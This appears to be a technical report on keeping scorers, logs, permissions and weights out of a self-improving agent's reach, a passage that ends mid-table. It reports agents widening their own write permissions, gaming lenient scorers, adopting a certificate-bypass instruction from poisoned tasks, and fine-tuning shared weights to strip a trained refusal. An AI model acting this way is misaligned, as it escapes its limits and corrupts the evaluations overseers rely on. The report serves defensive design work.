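# Write-authority separation in self-improving systems: what a candidate may edit and what must stay outside its reach

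## The self-improvement loop and the rule about write access

A self-improving system is software, usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly proposes changes to its own prompts, code, tools, memory or weights, tests the changed version and keeps some of the changes. Each proposed version is a candidate, and the agent or program that writes candidates is the proposer. The two can overlap, because in some systems a candidate can rewrite the proposer's instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, is one such system.

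A self-improving system keeps a change when the changed version scores better on some test. A candidate can therefore get accepted by doing better work, or by altering the test, the recorded results or the decision procedure. Write-authority separation is the practice of preventing such alterations. Designers declare an editable surface, the list of files, fields or weights that a candidate may change. They place whatever judges the candidate in protected domains, which are components under an identity and credentials that neither the candidate nor the proposer holds.

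### One turn of the loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a turn of the self-improvement loop into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. Its simplest example is a coding agent that repeatedly submits patches without testing them. The system finds this habit in its records, drafts a prompt that tells the agent to run tests first, tries the prompt on held-out coding tasks, and keeps it if the results are good enough. Later runs use the new prompt, including those that supply evidence for the next proposal.

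A finer division of the loop is more useful for questions of access, because measuring a result, recording it and acting on it can go wrong separately. The steps are then propose, run, measure, record, decide and release. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in enough detail to show what each step touches. The system is an agent for research problems whose answers a program or a body of data can check, and it is divided into a genome and a kernel. The genome holds the prompts, tools, skills and playbook of lessons that the system may edit. The kernel, which the agent cannot write to, holds the scorers, the archive of versions, the acceptance gate and the budget controls.

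| Step | Who acts | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A "meta agent" | Evidence from recent runs; its own prompt and procedure, which are genome files | One bounded edit to the genome, with a manifest giving the evidence, root cause and predicted fixes |
| Run | Agents using the edited genome, in a sandbox | The genome and the public part of each task | Solution files and a lab notebook |
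| Measure | Kernel | The solution, in a separate sandbox; hidden data where the task has any | Scores |
| Record | Kernel | Scores, and tool calls that it logged itself | Archive and reward log |
| Decide | Kernel | The changed files, the scores and the cost | Accept, reject, or hold for a human |
| Release | Kernel | The gate's verdict | The active version of the genome |

The meta agent and the candidate write only in the first two rows. The agents cannot change the kernel, but its operator fixed bugs in it and added search strategies by hand three times. The self-improvement half of the design has also had little testing. The system tried only once to get a playbook it had written through the gate, and the gate rejected it on cost. The Infinity Machine is good evidence of how to lay out the roles, but not of how much such a loop improves anything.

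### The rule

In Ganesan's version of the rule, which he credits to engineering practice, the genome includes anything the agent may have a legitimate reason to change and excludes anything that would let it change its own grade. More generally, a candidate may change itself but nothing else that affects the decision about it.

The same rule can be a condition on sets, in a formalisation that is this report's own. For a candidate $c$, let $D(c)$ be the set of all objects on which the acceptance decision depends. Let $W(c)$ be the candidate's effective write authority, meaning everything it can change in fact, directly or by making another component change it. The rule is then

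$$W(c) \cap D(c) \subseteq \{c\}.$$

The candidate belongs in $D(c)$, because the decision ought to depend on it. Scratch files and notebooks that no later step uses lie outside $D(c)$, so the candidate can write to them freely. The proposer's write authority has to meet the same condition, because a proposer that can edit the tests can tamper with the decision even if its candidate can't.

Most of the work is finding out what $D(c)$ contains. Suppose the scoring program is in a protected directory but imports a parsing library from a directory that the candidate may edit. The library is then in both sets and the condition fails, even though nobody gave the candidate access to the scorer. $D(c)$ also includes scores from earlier turns when the gate compares a candidate with the current version, so a candidate that can write to the log today can affect a decision next week.

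It may seem that any sensible definition of self-improvement would include this condition already. The one that Pu and colleagues give does not. They describe a system by its task policy $h$, the learning choices $B$ that shape the policy, and a function $\mathcal{U}$ that revises those choices, so that

$$\mathcal{U} : (B, h', F) \mapsto (B', \mathcal{U}'),$$

where a prime marks the version that a cycle leaves behind and $F$ is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts. The function $\mathcal{U}$ produces its own successor, and the evaluation of proposals is one of the stages that it covers. Nothing in the equation holds the acceptance criteria still. In their worked examples Pu and colleagues add that by stipulation: the task objective, the acceptance criteria and the resource budget stay fixed, even in the variant where the agent rewrites the procedure that revises its training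 rules. The condition on $W(c)$ turns that stipulation into a requirement on access.

One way to meet this condition is to make forbidden edits impossible to express. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the improving component can only emit changes to policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, in a format that has no term for the evaluation pipeline or the verifier, so no check has to catch out-of-scope edits. This works because the component can edit very little. A candidate that consists of arbitrary code can name any file, so the condition must be enforced from outside.

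### Read, write, execute and influence

Read, write, execute and influence are the four kinds of access that matter in the loop. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, used a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell listed the permitted privileges, which were read and write for data and execute for programs. The matrix has no entry for influence. A candidate influences an object when its behaviour changes what another component writes there, even though the candidate has no permission on the object.

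Systems that follow the same rule about write access can give proposers quite different read and execute access. Proposers in the Infinity Machine's search for solutions can read the public part of a task and run the local verifier that comes with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for tuning prompts, in which the model that drafts an edit never sees the evaluation code, runs no tests and cannot apply its own edit. Both arrangements can satisfy the rule, but they differ in how much the proposer learns about the metric. This difference matters for gaming, which is scoring well on an untouched metric without doing what its designers wanted to measure. It matters much less for tampering, which is changing the measurement, the record or the decision process.

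A candidate must be able to influence its score, or the score would measure nothing. Influence becomes write authority when the candidate can choose the contents of a protected object by some route other than doing the task, for instance by submitting an answer file that the scorer executes with its own privileges. The line between the two is not always sharp, and influence alone can also cause harm. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system whose meta-agent can modify both a task agent and its own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed certificates. The meta-agent responded with an ordinary edit to the agent's own instructions, which the system allowed, adding a standing instruction to bypass HTTPS certificate checks. Later versions inherited that instruction and wrote insecure code on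 harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

### Error, pressure and subversion

The causes of trouble also differ, and one of them is honest error. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent tested an edit to itself and saw the number of completed tasks rise, though never by more than two standard errors. It asked for confirmation on reserved tasks, where the gain did not hold up, and it withdrew the edit, explaining that it had fitted the edit to its tuning tasks. Write separation cannot prevent this kind of mistake, but it can keep the reserved tasks intact so that testing on them exposes it.

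Optimisation pressure can lead to gaming without any mistake or bad intent, because a search for higher scores picks up whatever raises them. Ganesan reports four occasions on which proposers gamed a lenient scorer, usually within a single iteration. The rule does not address these cases, because a proposer can exploit a lenient scorer without changing it. It does address the kind of incident that opens *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026). A user asked an agent to create a file, but the agent's settings barred it from writing in that user's home directory. The agent added the directory to its own list of writable locations and went ahead. Nothing in the account suggests hostility. The permission list blocked the task, and the agent could edit it. In a self-improving system, such a list must be in a protected domain, since anyone who can edit it can enlarge $W(c)$ at will.

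Deliberate subversion may come from an outside attacker or from a model pursuing its own aim. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) assumes the agent has been compromised and examines what operating-system defences can still do. Running the monitoring and backup components under a separate identity protects them from direct tampering. This does not protect state that the agent may legitimately edit, because good and malicious writes come from the same identity and go to the same files.

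The rule concerns what a candidate can do, so it covers tampering from any of these causes and leaves harmful edits inside the editable surface to other checks. How strong the enforcement must be depends on the cause. Anderson complained that the designers of commercial systems had considered only a benign environment, in which violations are accidents, and that their controls could not withstand a malicious user. A read-only flag that the candidate could unset is probably enough against honest error, but the home-directory incident suggests that it is not enough against an agent with a task to finish.

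### Separation of duties and the reference monitor

The rule is much older than self-improving software. Accountants have long divided the work of authorising a transaction, holding the asset, keeping the record and reconciling the books so that no one person can do all of it. Requiring two signatures on a cheque is a familiar example. *L3M* (2026) applies this separation of duties to a runtime for self-improving agents, where no party that can author an effect may also authorise it. An agent may edit a build file, but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash of the exact bytes the human read, so any later edit cancels it. Agents can issue grants to their children but never to themselves.

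*EvoAgent* (2026) has a similar split for learned skills. The agent's tool can read skills and propose new ones, but a proposal takes effect only after a separate confirmation, which applies the stored copy of the proposal. This prevents a proposer from showing the reviewer one text and installing another. In an earlier release of EvoAgent, only the front end enforced the confirmation of extracted skills. That separation was weak because a request that bypassed the front end would not be checked. The split in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is incomplete in a different way. The drafting model cannot apply its edit, but one orchestrating agent both runs the evaluations and applies the approved edits. The design deliberately combines these roles to have a single point for deterministic checks, but this leaves open who checks the orchestrator.

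A division of duties has to be enforced, and Anderson proposed the reference monitor to do this. It checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. Anderson set three requirements for it.

- It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that a user can alter secures nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
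- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson checked the operating system GCOS III against this list. Most of it ran in a state where the hardware suspended its memory checks, so the checks did not always apply. The whole operating system could not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

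*Invocation* has a direct counterpart in the loop. On the platform in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), no caller can skip the evaluation of a candidate, and if the evaluation fails or cannot run, the platform deploys nothing. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a monitor for agents cannot be a rule in the prompt, because the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control is in the same input and can override it. Moving the monitor outside the model is necessary, but it achieves little if some path avoids the check. Keeping the trusted code small is harder. Besides the gate, the Infinity Machine's kernel contains a job daemon, the scorers, the archive, the budget controls, and the machinery for choosing strategies and models.

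### How a trusted evaluator can read an untrusted candidate

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, is the closest to an explicit statement of the rule. Every subject and piece of data has an integrity level. A subject may not write to data above its own level ("no write up"), and it may not read data below its level, since bad data can corrupt any subject that relies on it. If the candidate has a low level and the scorer, logs and gate have a high one, "no write up" prevents the candidate from editing them, which is the rule about write access.

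"No read down" causes the difficulty, because an evaluator has to read the candidate's output and usually has to run its code. A strict interpretation of Biba forbids both, so nobody could test a candidate. Letting the evaluator read the output and tracking the taint does not help much. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for language-model agents, uses integrity labels under which any mixture of trusted and untrusted values counts as untrusted. Under that scheme, a score computed from the candidate's output is untrusted, and so is any decision based on it. *Kairos* also notes that tracking individual values through a language model's inference remains an open problem, so its monitor has to re-establish labels at the boundary.

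David Clark and David Wilson proposed a solution in a paper on commercial security policy. A workshop met in response to the paper in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. A business has to produce reliable books from unreliable input. In the Clark–Wilson model, only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change the protected data. A procedure that accepts untrusted input must either convert each possible value of that input into a valid protected item or reject it. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it, and each run appends enough information to a log to reconstruct what happened.

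In the loop, the candidate's output is the untrusted input, the scorer is the certified procedure and the score is the protected item. The score can be trusted, whatever the candidate is like, because someone certified the scorer beforehand. One of the Infinity Machine's tasks was to find a small sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. If the verifier is correct, it counts the comparisons in each submitted network that sorts and rejects every other file, so a candidate can get a score only by submitting a network that sorts.

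That last condition matters most. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, an agent writes the verifier. The kernel then runs it on at least four cases with known outcomes, and a second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts. These checks certify the verifier on a sample, whereas Clark and Wilson required certification for every possible value. In one of the three autonomous runs, the score's direction was wrong and none of the checks caught it. Corroboration is a further safeguard. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which names Biba and Clark–Wilson as predecessors, raises the authority of a stored memory only when at least two independent parties support it. Similarly, the Infinity Machine has a fresh agent, which never sees the verifier, write its own checker for the final result, and the kernel compares the two values.

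Certification gets much harder when the scorer is a language model. As *Ring-0 by Default* points out, a model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls. Nobody knows how to show that such a model will handle every possible text correctly, so a language-model judge has at best been tested on some of the inputs a candidate might send it.

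## Which components a candidate may edit

To apply the rule about write access, designers must decide which side of the boundary each component of a system belongs on. Most components are part of the harness, everything around a language model that shapes its work: prompts, tools, memory and control code. Folders and file types are a poor guide to which components a candidate may edit. One of the three harness design patterns listed in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) is using the file system as persistent memory. An agent's lessons, tools and score records may all be text files a few folders apart, and an agent with a shell can edit any of them equally easily.

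### A sorting test

Suppose that a candidate hands in exactly the same work as before, but one component has changed. The component belongs in a protected domain if the change could still alter any of these:

- the grade that the work receives
- the evidence for the grade, such as logs and stored scores
- the candidate's permissions, including its limits on time and money
- the decision to keep or release the candidate

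The answers have to stay fixed because any useful edit changes the score. A better prompt raises the score only by producing better answers, while a more lenient scorer raises the score of the same answers.

| Component | Effect of an edit when the work stays the same | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None, unless a judge or monitor loads the same file | Editable |
| Tools | None, unless the scorer also calls them or they run with wider credentials than the candidate's | Editable |
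| Skills (stored instructions for recurring jobs) | None | Editable |
| Memory | None if only the agent reads it; changes the evidence if the gate reads scores from it | Editable, with official scores elsewhere |
| Middleware (code that manages context, execution and recovery) | None for code that shortens context or retries failed calls; changes permissions if the code meters spending or blocks actions | Split by function |
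| Improvement procedure | None if it only writes proposals; changes the decision if it also picks which versions survive | Editable, without the selection step |
| Model choice | Depends on what else runs on the same model | Protected by default |
| Reasoning budget | Changes how much the candidate may spend | Protected |
| Scorer | Changes the grade | Protected |
| Test data | Changes the grade | Protected |
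| Logs | Changes the evidence | Protected |
| Release script | Changes the decision | Protected |

Whether a candidate may edit a component depends on what the component does, not on its name. For example, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system that lets an agent edit middleware freely, while the Infinity Machine keeps the middleware that enforces its budget in the kernel. Both choices are sensible, because "middleware" covers code that helps the agent work as well as code that limits it.

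Whether a candidate may edit its memory depends on which components read it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an agent wrote itself a performance tracker, which stored the scores of earlier versions in a file so that later edits could build on what had worked. An error in that file would affect only the next proposal, because the official scores came from an evaluator that the agent could not edit. If an acceptance gate read its scores from the file, the file would need to be protected from the agent's edits.

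The Infinity Machine also has a small flaw by this test. It turns recurring lessons into skills, and each skill must first pass a fixture, which is a small stored test. But the fixtures are in the editable genome with the skills, so an edit to a fixture can change the evidence for promoting a skill. The damage is probably limited, because every change to the genome still has to pass the kernel's gate.

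### An example layout

The example here is an invented coding agent that fixes bugs in software repositories and improves itself by rewriting its own prompts and tools. A similar real agent, described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), edited its own code and went from solving 17% to 53% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The invented system has ten directories, each with one owner, and only the owner may write there.

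```
DIRECTORY            OWNER       CONTENTS
candidate/prompts/   proposer    instructions to the model
candidate/tools/     proposer    code for searching and editing files
candidate/notes/     proposer    lessons from earlier attempts
scratch/             candidate   working copies of the repositories
config/              operator    model name, reasoning budget, permissions
dev/                 operator    development tasks and their scoring code
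hidden/              operator    hidden acceptance tests
logs/                recorder    tool calls, scores, changed files
gate/                operator    acceptance gate and release script
live/                releaser    the version now in use
```

The operator is the person responsible for the system. The recorder and the releaser are small services with their own credentials. The scoring code in `dev/` runs under a separate identity, which can send a result to the recorder but can't write anything else. The candidate may edit only the first three directories.

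The candidate can edit the repositories' unit tests in its working copy, and often should, since fixing a bug usually includes adding a test for it. The scorer must therefore take only the candidate's patch from `scratch/` and run it against the tests in `dev/`. If the scorer ran the tests in the working copy, the candidate could pass by deleting the ones that fail.

Saponati's *research loops* makes a similar split in a small real system, where agents try to lower a language model's validation loss. The loss function is among the paths the agents cannot modify. An agent that could edit the function could lower the loss by redefining it.

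### Three working partitions

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) automates adapting a harness to a new model. One agent attempts coding tasks, a second reads the records and reports why attempts failed, and a third, the Evolve Agent, edits the first agent's harness. That harness has seven types of component, each stored as files in a fixed place: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool implementations, middleware, skills, sub-agent configurations and long-term memory. The Evolve Agent can write only in those places. It can read but not change the directory of runs, the tracer that records them, the verifier and the model configuration, and it cannot delete the original system prompt. According to Lin and colleagues, these restrictions block shortcuts such as disabling the verifier, swapping the model and raising the reasoning budget.

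The Infinity Machine and Hyperagents go further than AHE by making the improvement procedure editable. In Hyperagents, the task agent and the meta agent are parts of one program, and the meta agent may change any part of it.

| | AHE | Infinity Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and memory | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Improvement procedure | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
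| Model | Fixed | Chosen by the kernel | Fixed |
| Limits on effort | Reasoning setting fixed | Spending cap and cost test fixed | Iteration count and timeout fixed |
| Scorer and test data | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Fate of an edit | The loop reverts it if the next round's results go against it | The gate accepts it, rejects it or holds it for a human | Every version that runs joins an archive, and a fixed rule picks which ones to develop further |

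All three systems keep the scorer and the test data out of the candidate's reach. They differ most in how they treat the improvement procedure and in what happens to an edit after the proposer makes it.

The Infinity Machine has the most explicit checks. Its kernel first confirms that an edit changes only genome paths, touches at most 12 files and leaves every kernel file identical byte for byte. It then grades the candidate on two sets of tasks, one that the proposer has evidence from and one held out. On a scale from 0 to 1, neither score may fall by more than 0.03, which Ganesan treats as noise, and the candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much as the current version. A gain above 0.3 goes to a human for review. The byte comparison directly protects the kernel from edits. The 12-file limit keeps each change small enough for someone to work out what it did, but it doesn't prevent gaming,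 since a small edit to a prompt can game a metric as well as a large one can.

These thresholds have hardly been used beyond the one playbook that the gate rejected. Ganesan reports that the operator's manual changes to the harness were decisive for several of the research results.

More evidence supports AHE. Lin and colleagues started with a deliberately bare harness, whose only tool ran shell commands, and ran the loop for ten iterations over about 32 hours. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, a human-designed harness, reached 71.9%.

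That gain probably overestimates the improvement on new work. It comes from one campaign, the 89 tasks used to measure it also guided the edits, and the reported harness is the best of ten iterations. The harness seems to carry over to new models better than to new tasks. When Lin and colleagues moved it unchanged to SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, against 75.2% for the bare harness, though it used 12% fewer tokens. On the original Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, it added between 5.1 and 10.1 percentage points with models from three other families.

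Zhang and colleagues ran each version of Hyperagents five times and reported medians with 95% confidence intervals. On paper review, where the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the test score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 (interval 0.590 to 0.750). The starting score is misleading, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. On robotics, where the agent designed reward functions for training a simulated robot and was tested on making the robot raise its torso as high as possible, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436). On Polyglot, a coding benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, similar to the older Darwin Gödel Machine's result with a fixed, hand-written step for choosing what to improve.

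The more informative comparison is with a run in which the meta agent could not change itself. That run scored 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on robotics, both significantly worse than Hyperagents. However, the frozen meta agent was very crude, with only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. When Zhang and colleagues instead adapted the fixed procedure of the Darwin Gödel Machine to each domain by hand, the adapted version scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the difference from Hyperagents was not statistically significant. An editable improvement procedure can apparently replace an engineer's tuning, but the results don't show that it beats a good fixed procedure.

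Some evidence suggests that the meta agents learned something general. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave them 50 iterations to build a grader for olympiad mathematics. Their graders reached a median score of 0.630, while the original meta agent's graders stayed at 0.0. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure. The advantage shrank with time. After 200 iterations with self-modification switched on, systems that started from evolved agents scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, not a significant difference.

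### How wide to make the surface

Letting a candidate edit only a small part of the system can limit improvement, because some faults lie outside that part. For example, editing a prompt won't fix code that sends a request to the wrong tool. Lin and colleagues tested two methods that learn lessons in text and leave the rest of the harness alone, starting both from the same bare harness as AHE. One finished at 68.9%, slightly below where it began, and the other at 72.3%. They also added parts of the finished AHE harness to the bare one, one at a time. The tools, the middleware and the long-term memory each helped on their own, but the new system prompt alone made performance worse, so a system that could edit only its prompt would have missed most of the gain.

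The Infinity Machine gives each proposer a named strategy, such as an aggressive rewrite or an exhaustive search of small cases, and keeps the lists of strategies in the kernel. Ganesan acknowledges that the operator added some strategies by hand, mostly after watching runs fail, and that these additions were kernel changes under the system's own rules and shaped later results. By the sorting test, the text of a strategy could have been in the genome, because rewording it doesn't change the grade of a finished solution. The kernel should keep the statistics on which strategy has worked best, because they are evidence. The system seems to have restricted edits more than safety required, so a person had to make useful changes that the system could have proposed.

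A wide editable surface, however, makes gains hard to attribute. In AHE's harness, the gains from individual components did not add up when the components were combined. On the 30 hardest tasks, the complete harness scored 53.3%, below Codex at 56.7%, yet the bare harness with only the evolved memory added beat Codex. An edit that helps when a system accepts it can become harmful a few edits later. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) counts such interactions between updates among the central constraints on self-improvement, along with feedback quality and independent validation.

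Attribution gets even harder when the candidate can change how much compute it uses. Hyperagents are allowed to change the number of model calls they make, within a time limit. Zhang and colleagues compare methods by iterations without matching compute, so some of the measured gain may come from extra calls. A designer might accept the extra calls but would want to know how much of the gain came from them. The cost test in the Infinity Machine's gate is one way to address this.

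AHE leaves many components editable and addresses part of the difficulty by keeping good records. It commits each edit separately to version control, so the loop can undo changes to one file without losing the rest, and it records a prediction of each edit's effects. It also starts from a bare harness, because with an already tuned one it would be unclear whether a gain came from the loop. However, Lin and colleagues found that the Evolve Agent predicted quite reliably which tasks an edit would fix but could not foresee which ones it would break.

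Neither argument justifies letting candidates edit the scorer. A designer can make tools, middleware and the writing of proposals editable without letting the candidate influence its grade, so a wide editable surface can still satisfy the rule. The real disagreement is over whether candidates should eventually be able to edit the evaluation too. Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including how it selects and evaluates versions. They describe extending the editable region to the evaluation protocols, the execution environment and eventually the hardware as future work. For now, they keep the evaluator and task data fixed for safety, to prevent gaming and to keep runs comparable.

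One experiment let agents rewrite the rule that picks which versions to develop further. The system began with random selection and let the newest version in the archive choose. Averaged over paper review and robotics, test scores reached 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of the differences was significant. In every run the agents reinvented a standard method for balancing promising options against untried ones. One of their formulas also gave a bonus for recency. That is an ordinary search heuristic, but it would also favour the newest version, which was the one choosing. Nothing suggests that the agent intended this, but it shows how a candidate with a say in selection can help itself without recognisable tampering.

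The argument for also letting candidates edit the evaluator is that a fixed one may eventually limit improvement in the rest of the system. Progress in Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason. If they are right, the operator or a separate system with its own credentials could supply harder tasks and better scoring, which would raise the limit without giving candidates write access to their own tests. Wen concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. On this evidence, there is good reason to let candidates edit much of the agent, but little to extend that access to the evaluator.

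### Model choice

The model itself is the hardest component to classify as editable or protected. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a foundation model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, so swapping the model replaces one of the agent's two main parts. AHE and Hyperagents fix the model, and in the Infinity Machine the kernel selects it, although a swap seems like a change that a self-improving system should consider.

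Under the sorting test, whether a candidate may replace a model depends on whether other components run on it. If only the candidate uses the model, replacing it cannot change the grade of the same answers, so the swap isn't tampering. There are still practical reasons to forbid it. A stronger or more expensive model can hide the effect of every other edit, and the benefit may come entirely from spending more. A designer who measures cost and tests each swap separately could reasonably allow it.

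*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security lab Irregular in September 2026, describes a test of that situation. One open-weights model, whose parameters users can download and alter, powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain language into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented, and it initially got every held-out query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users kept getting incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training utilities and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version.

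The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service. This replaced both the model behind the application and the one that would power future instances of the agent. Irregular found that agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to weights and training tools, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even without any hint of training in the task or repository, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

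Two further tests examined what else such an update could change. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, which identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen, the researchers planted six invented values in the fine-tuning data. The updated model could reproduce three: an API key, an email address and a home address. For the second test, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent wrote a program containing the competitors' names that generated training examples in a loop, so it didn't need the model to produce answers it would refuse to give. Training on those examples removed the refusal.

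Irregular deliberately gave the agent every tool it needed in these tests, so they show that such a replacement can happen but provide little evidence of how often it would. They do show that shared weights belong outside a candidate's reach. A trained refusal restricts what the agent will do, and the agent removed it by editing the weights, so the answer to the question about permissions is yes. The edit also affected every other service on the same model. In a self-improving system, those services might include the judge that grades candidates, and a candidate that fine-tuned the shared model would then be changing its own judge. Even AHE would have a version of this problem without its read-only model configuration, because the agent that reports on failures and the Evolve Agent run on the same base model as the agent they are improving.

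Protecting the configuration file may not be enough to stop a candidate from changing the model. In the example layout, the operator owns `config/`, so a candidate cannot name a different model. But if the weights are in a local folder that the candidate can write to, it can replace them under the same name without touching `config/`. The weights folder therefore also needs an owner other than the candidate. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify models at all and, separately, how the resulting model is evaluated and approved, because training and deployment can each be legitimate even when nobody has authorised the combination.

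Weights can still be editable if the candidate works on its own copy. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, does this with a 27-billion-parameter model. As The Rio Times reports in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its own weights, graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python workspace from which it could not start any training. It could use at most 20 trial runs of itself to check an edit, and then had to submit or withdraw it. The final measurement used 490 problems the model had never seen.

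Eight sessions under the second of two protocols produced three submitted edits and five withdrawals. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The preprint calls for a person to approve every model made this way, which is stricter than what any of the three harness-editing systems requires for a routine change. The stricter condition is reasonable because a reviewer cannot read the effects of an edit to the weights the way they can read an edit to a prompt.

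## Permissions and how the boundary is enforced

Permissions need protection before anything else, because whoever can edit them can edit everything else. Suppose the coding agent in the example layout cannot write to `dev/`, which holds the scoring code, but can write to `config/`, which holds its permissions. It can still change its grade in two edits, by giving itself access to `dev/` and then rewriting the scorer. It can edit the hidden tests, the logs and the release script the same way. One writable permission file therefore brings every other protected component into the candidate's effective write authority, $W(c)$.

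A writable scorer is also a serious fault, but the damage is more limited. In the example layout, the scoring code runs under an identity that can only send results to the recorder, so a candidate that rewrote the scorer could give itself any grade but could not use that identity to change the release script.

Extra permissions can also outlive the version that acquired them, since a self-improving system builds each version from an earlier one. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, includes a rule against this: a modified harness may never grant itself broader access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. If $P_n$ is the set of permissions held by the $n$th version in a line of descent, every self-edit has to satisfy

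$$P_{n+1} \subseteq P_n,$$

so no version can exceed the first one unless somebody outside the loop grants it more.

This rule is strict because a system cannot regain a permission it has given up. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which a small agent may request wider permissions when a task seems to need them, but only within a set $E$ that someone else has defined. Its permissions can grow and shrink as long as $P_n \subseteq E$. No prohibited action went through in AgentBetta's evaluation, but all the agents compared ran on the same enforcement layer, so the result is due to that layer rather than AgentBetta's own design.

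Both rules assume that the agent cannot edit the record of $P_n$ or $E$. How safe that assumption is depends on what enforces it.

### What has to fail

A useful way to rank the means of enforcement is to ask what must go wrong before a forbidden write gets through.

| Means of enforcement | What must fail |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model ignores the instruction or does not see that it applies |
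| Check inside one tool | The check misses a case, or the candidate reaches the file by another route |
| Operating-system accounts and read-only mounts | An administrator sets a permission wrongly, the candidate obtains another account, or the operating system has a flaw |
| Separate container | Somebody makes a protected file writable from inside the container, or the container software or the operating system under it has a flaw |
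| Separate machine with its own credentials | The credentials leak, or a service that the machine offers over the network has a flaw |
| Separate organisation | People in the other organisation make the change or hand over access, or its systems have a flaw that the candidate can reach |

The ranking assumes that each option is set up properly. For example, a container with the scorer's directory mounted as writable is worse than a plain separate account.

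A prompt is the easiest of these to set up and can express rules that would be hard to write as code. *RSIGAME* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds video games, then repeatedly plays and edits them. Each game comes with recorded inputs, which the evaluator replays to score it. The editing agent's prompt includes an instruction to leave the folder of recordings alone, because "changing them changes the exam, not the game". Giving the reason may help the model apply the rule. But the folder appears to be inside the project that the agent is editing, and the prompt cannot stop the agent from writing to it.

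The gains that Wu and colleagues report probably do not come from altered recordings. In a separate test, agents that had never seen the recordings freely played the original and improved versions of 20 games and described what happened. A judge comparing their descriptions preferred the improved version for 17 of the 20 games.

### A prompt and a write-time check compared

In *What May an Agent Change About Itself?*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) measured how much better a check inside a tool works than an instruction in the prompt. They did the study because an agent had given itself access to a user's home directory. The software that ran the agent keeps its whole set-up in one configuration file, and every agent gets a tool for changing that file one field at a time. The tool doesn't require confirmation from anyone, and a change takes effect when the agent next starts. The tool is worth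 having because agents did worse when they could not name a setting they were missing.

Hossain and Mahmud sort the fields into three classes:

- *Capability* fields set what the agent can do, such as its tools and schedules.
- *Scope* fields set where the agent may act and who may reach it.
- *Gate* fields control the mechanism that enforces those limits.

Hossain and Mahmud's agent may change capability fields when asked, but never scope or gate fields. This rule is close to the sorting test for components, except that it treats model settings as a capability. A self-improving system should normally protect the choice of model and the reasoning budget, but their agent serves a user and faces no acceptance gate, so its model settings cannot affect a decision about keeping it.

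They enforce the rule with a check in the configuration tool, which they call a containment floor. It covers six fields.

| Field | Class | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
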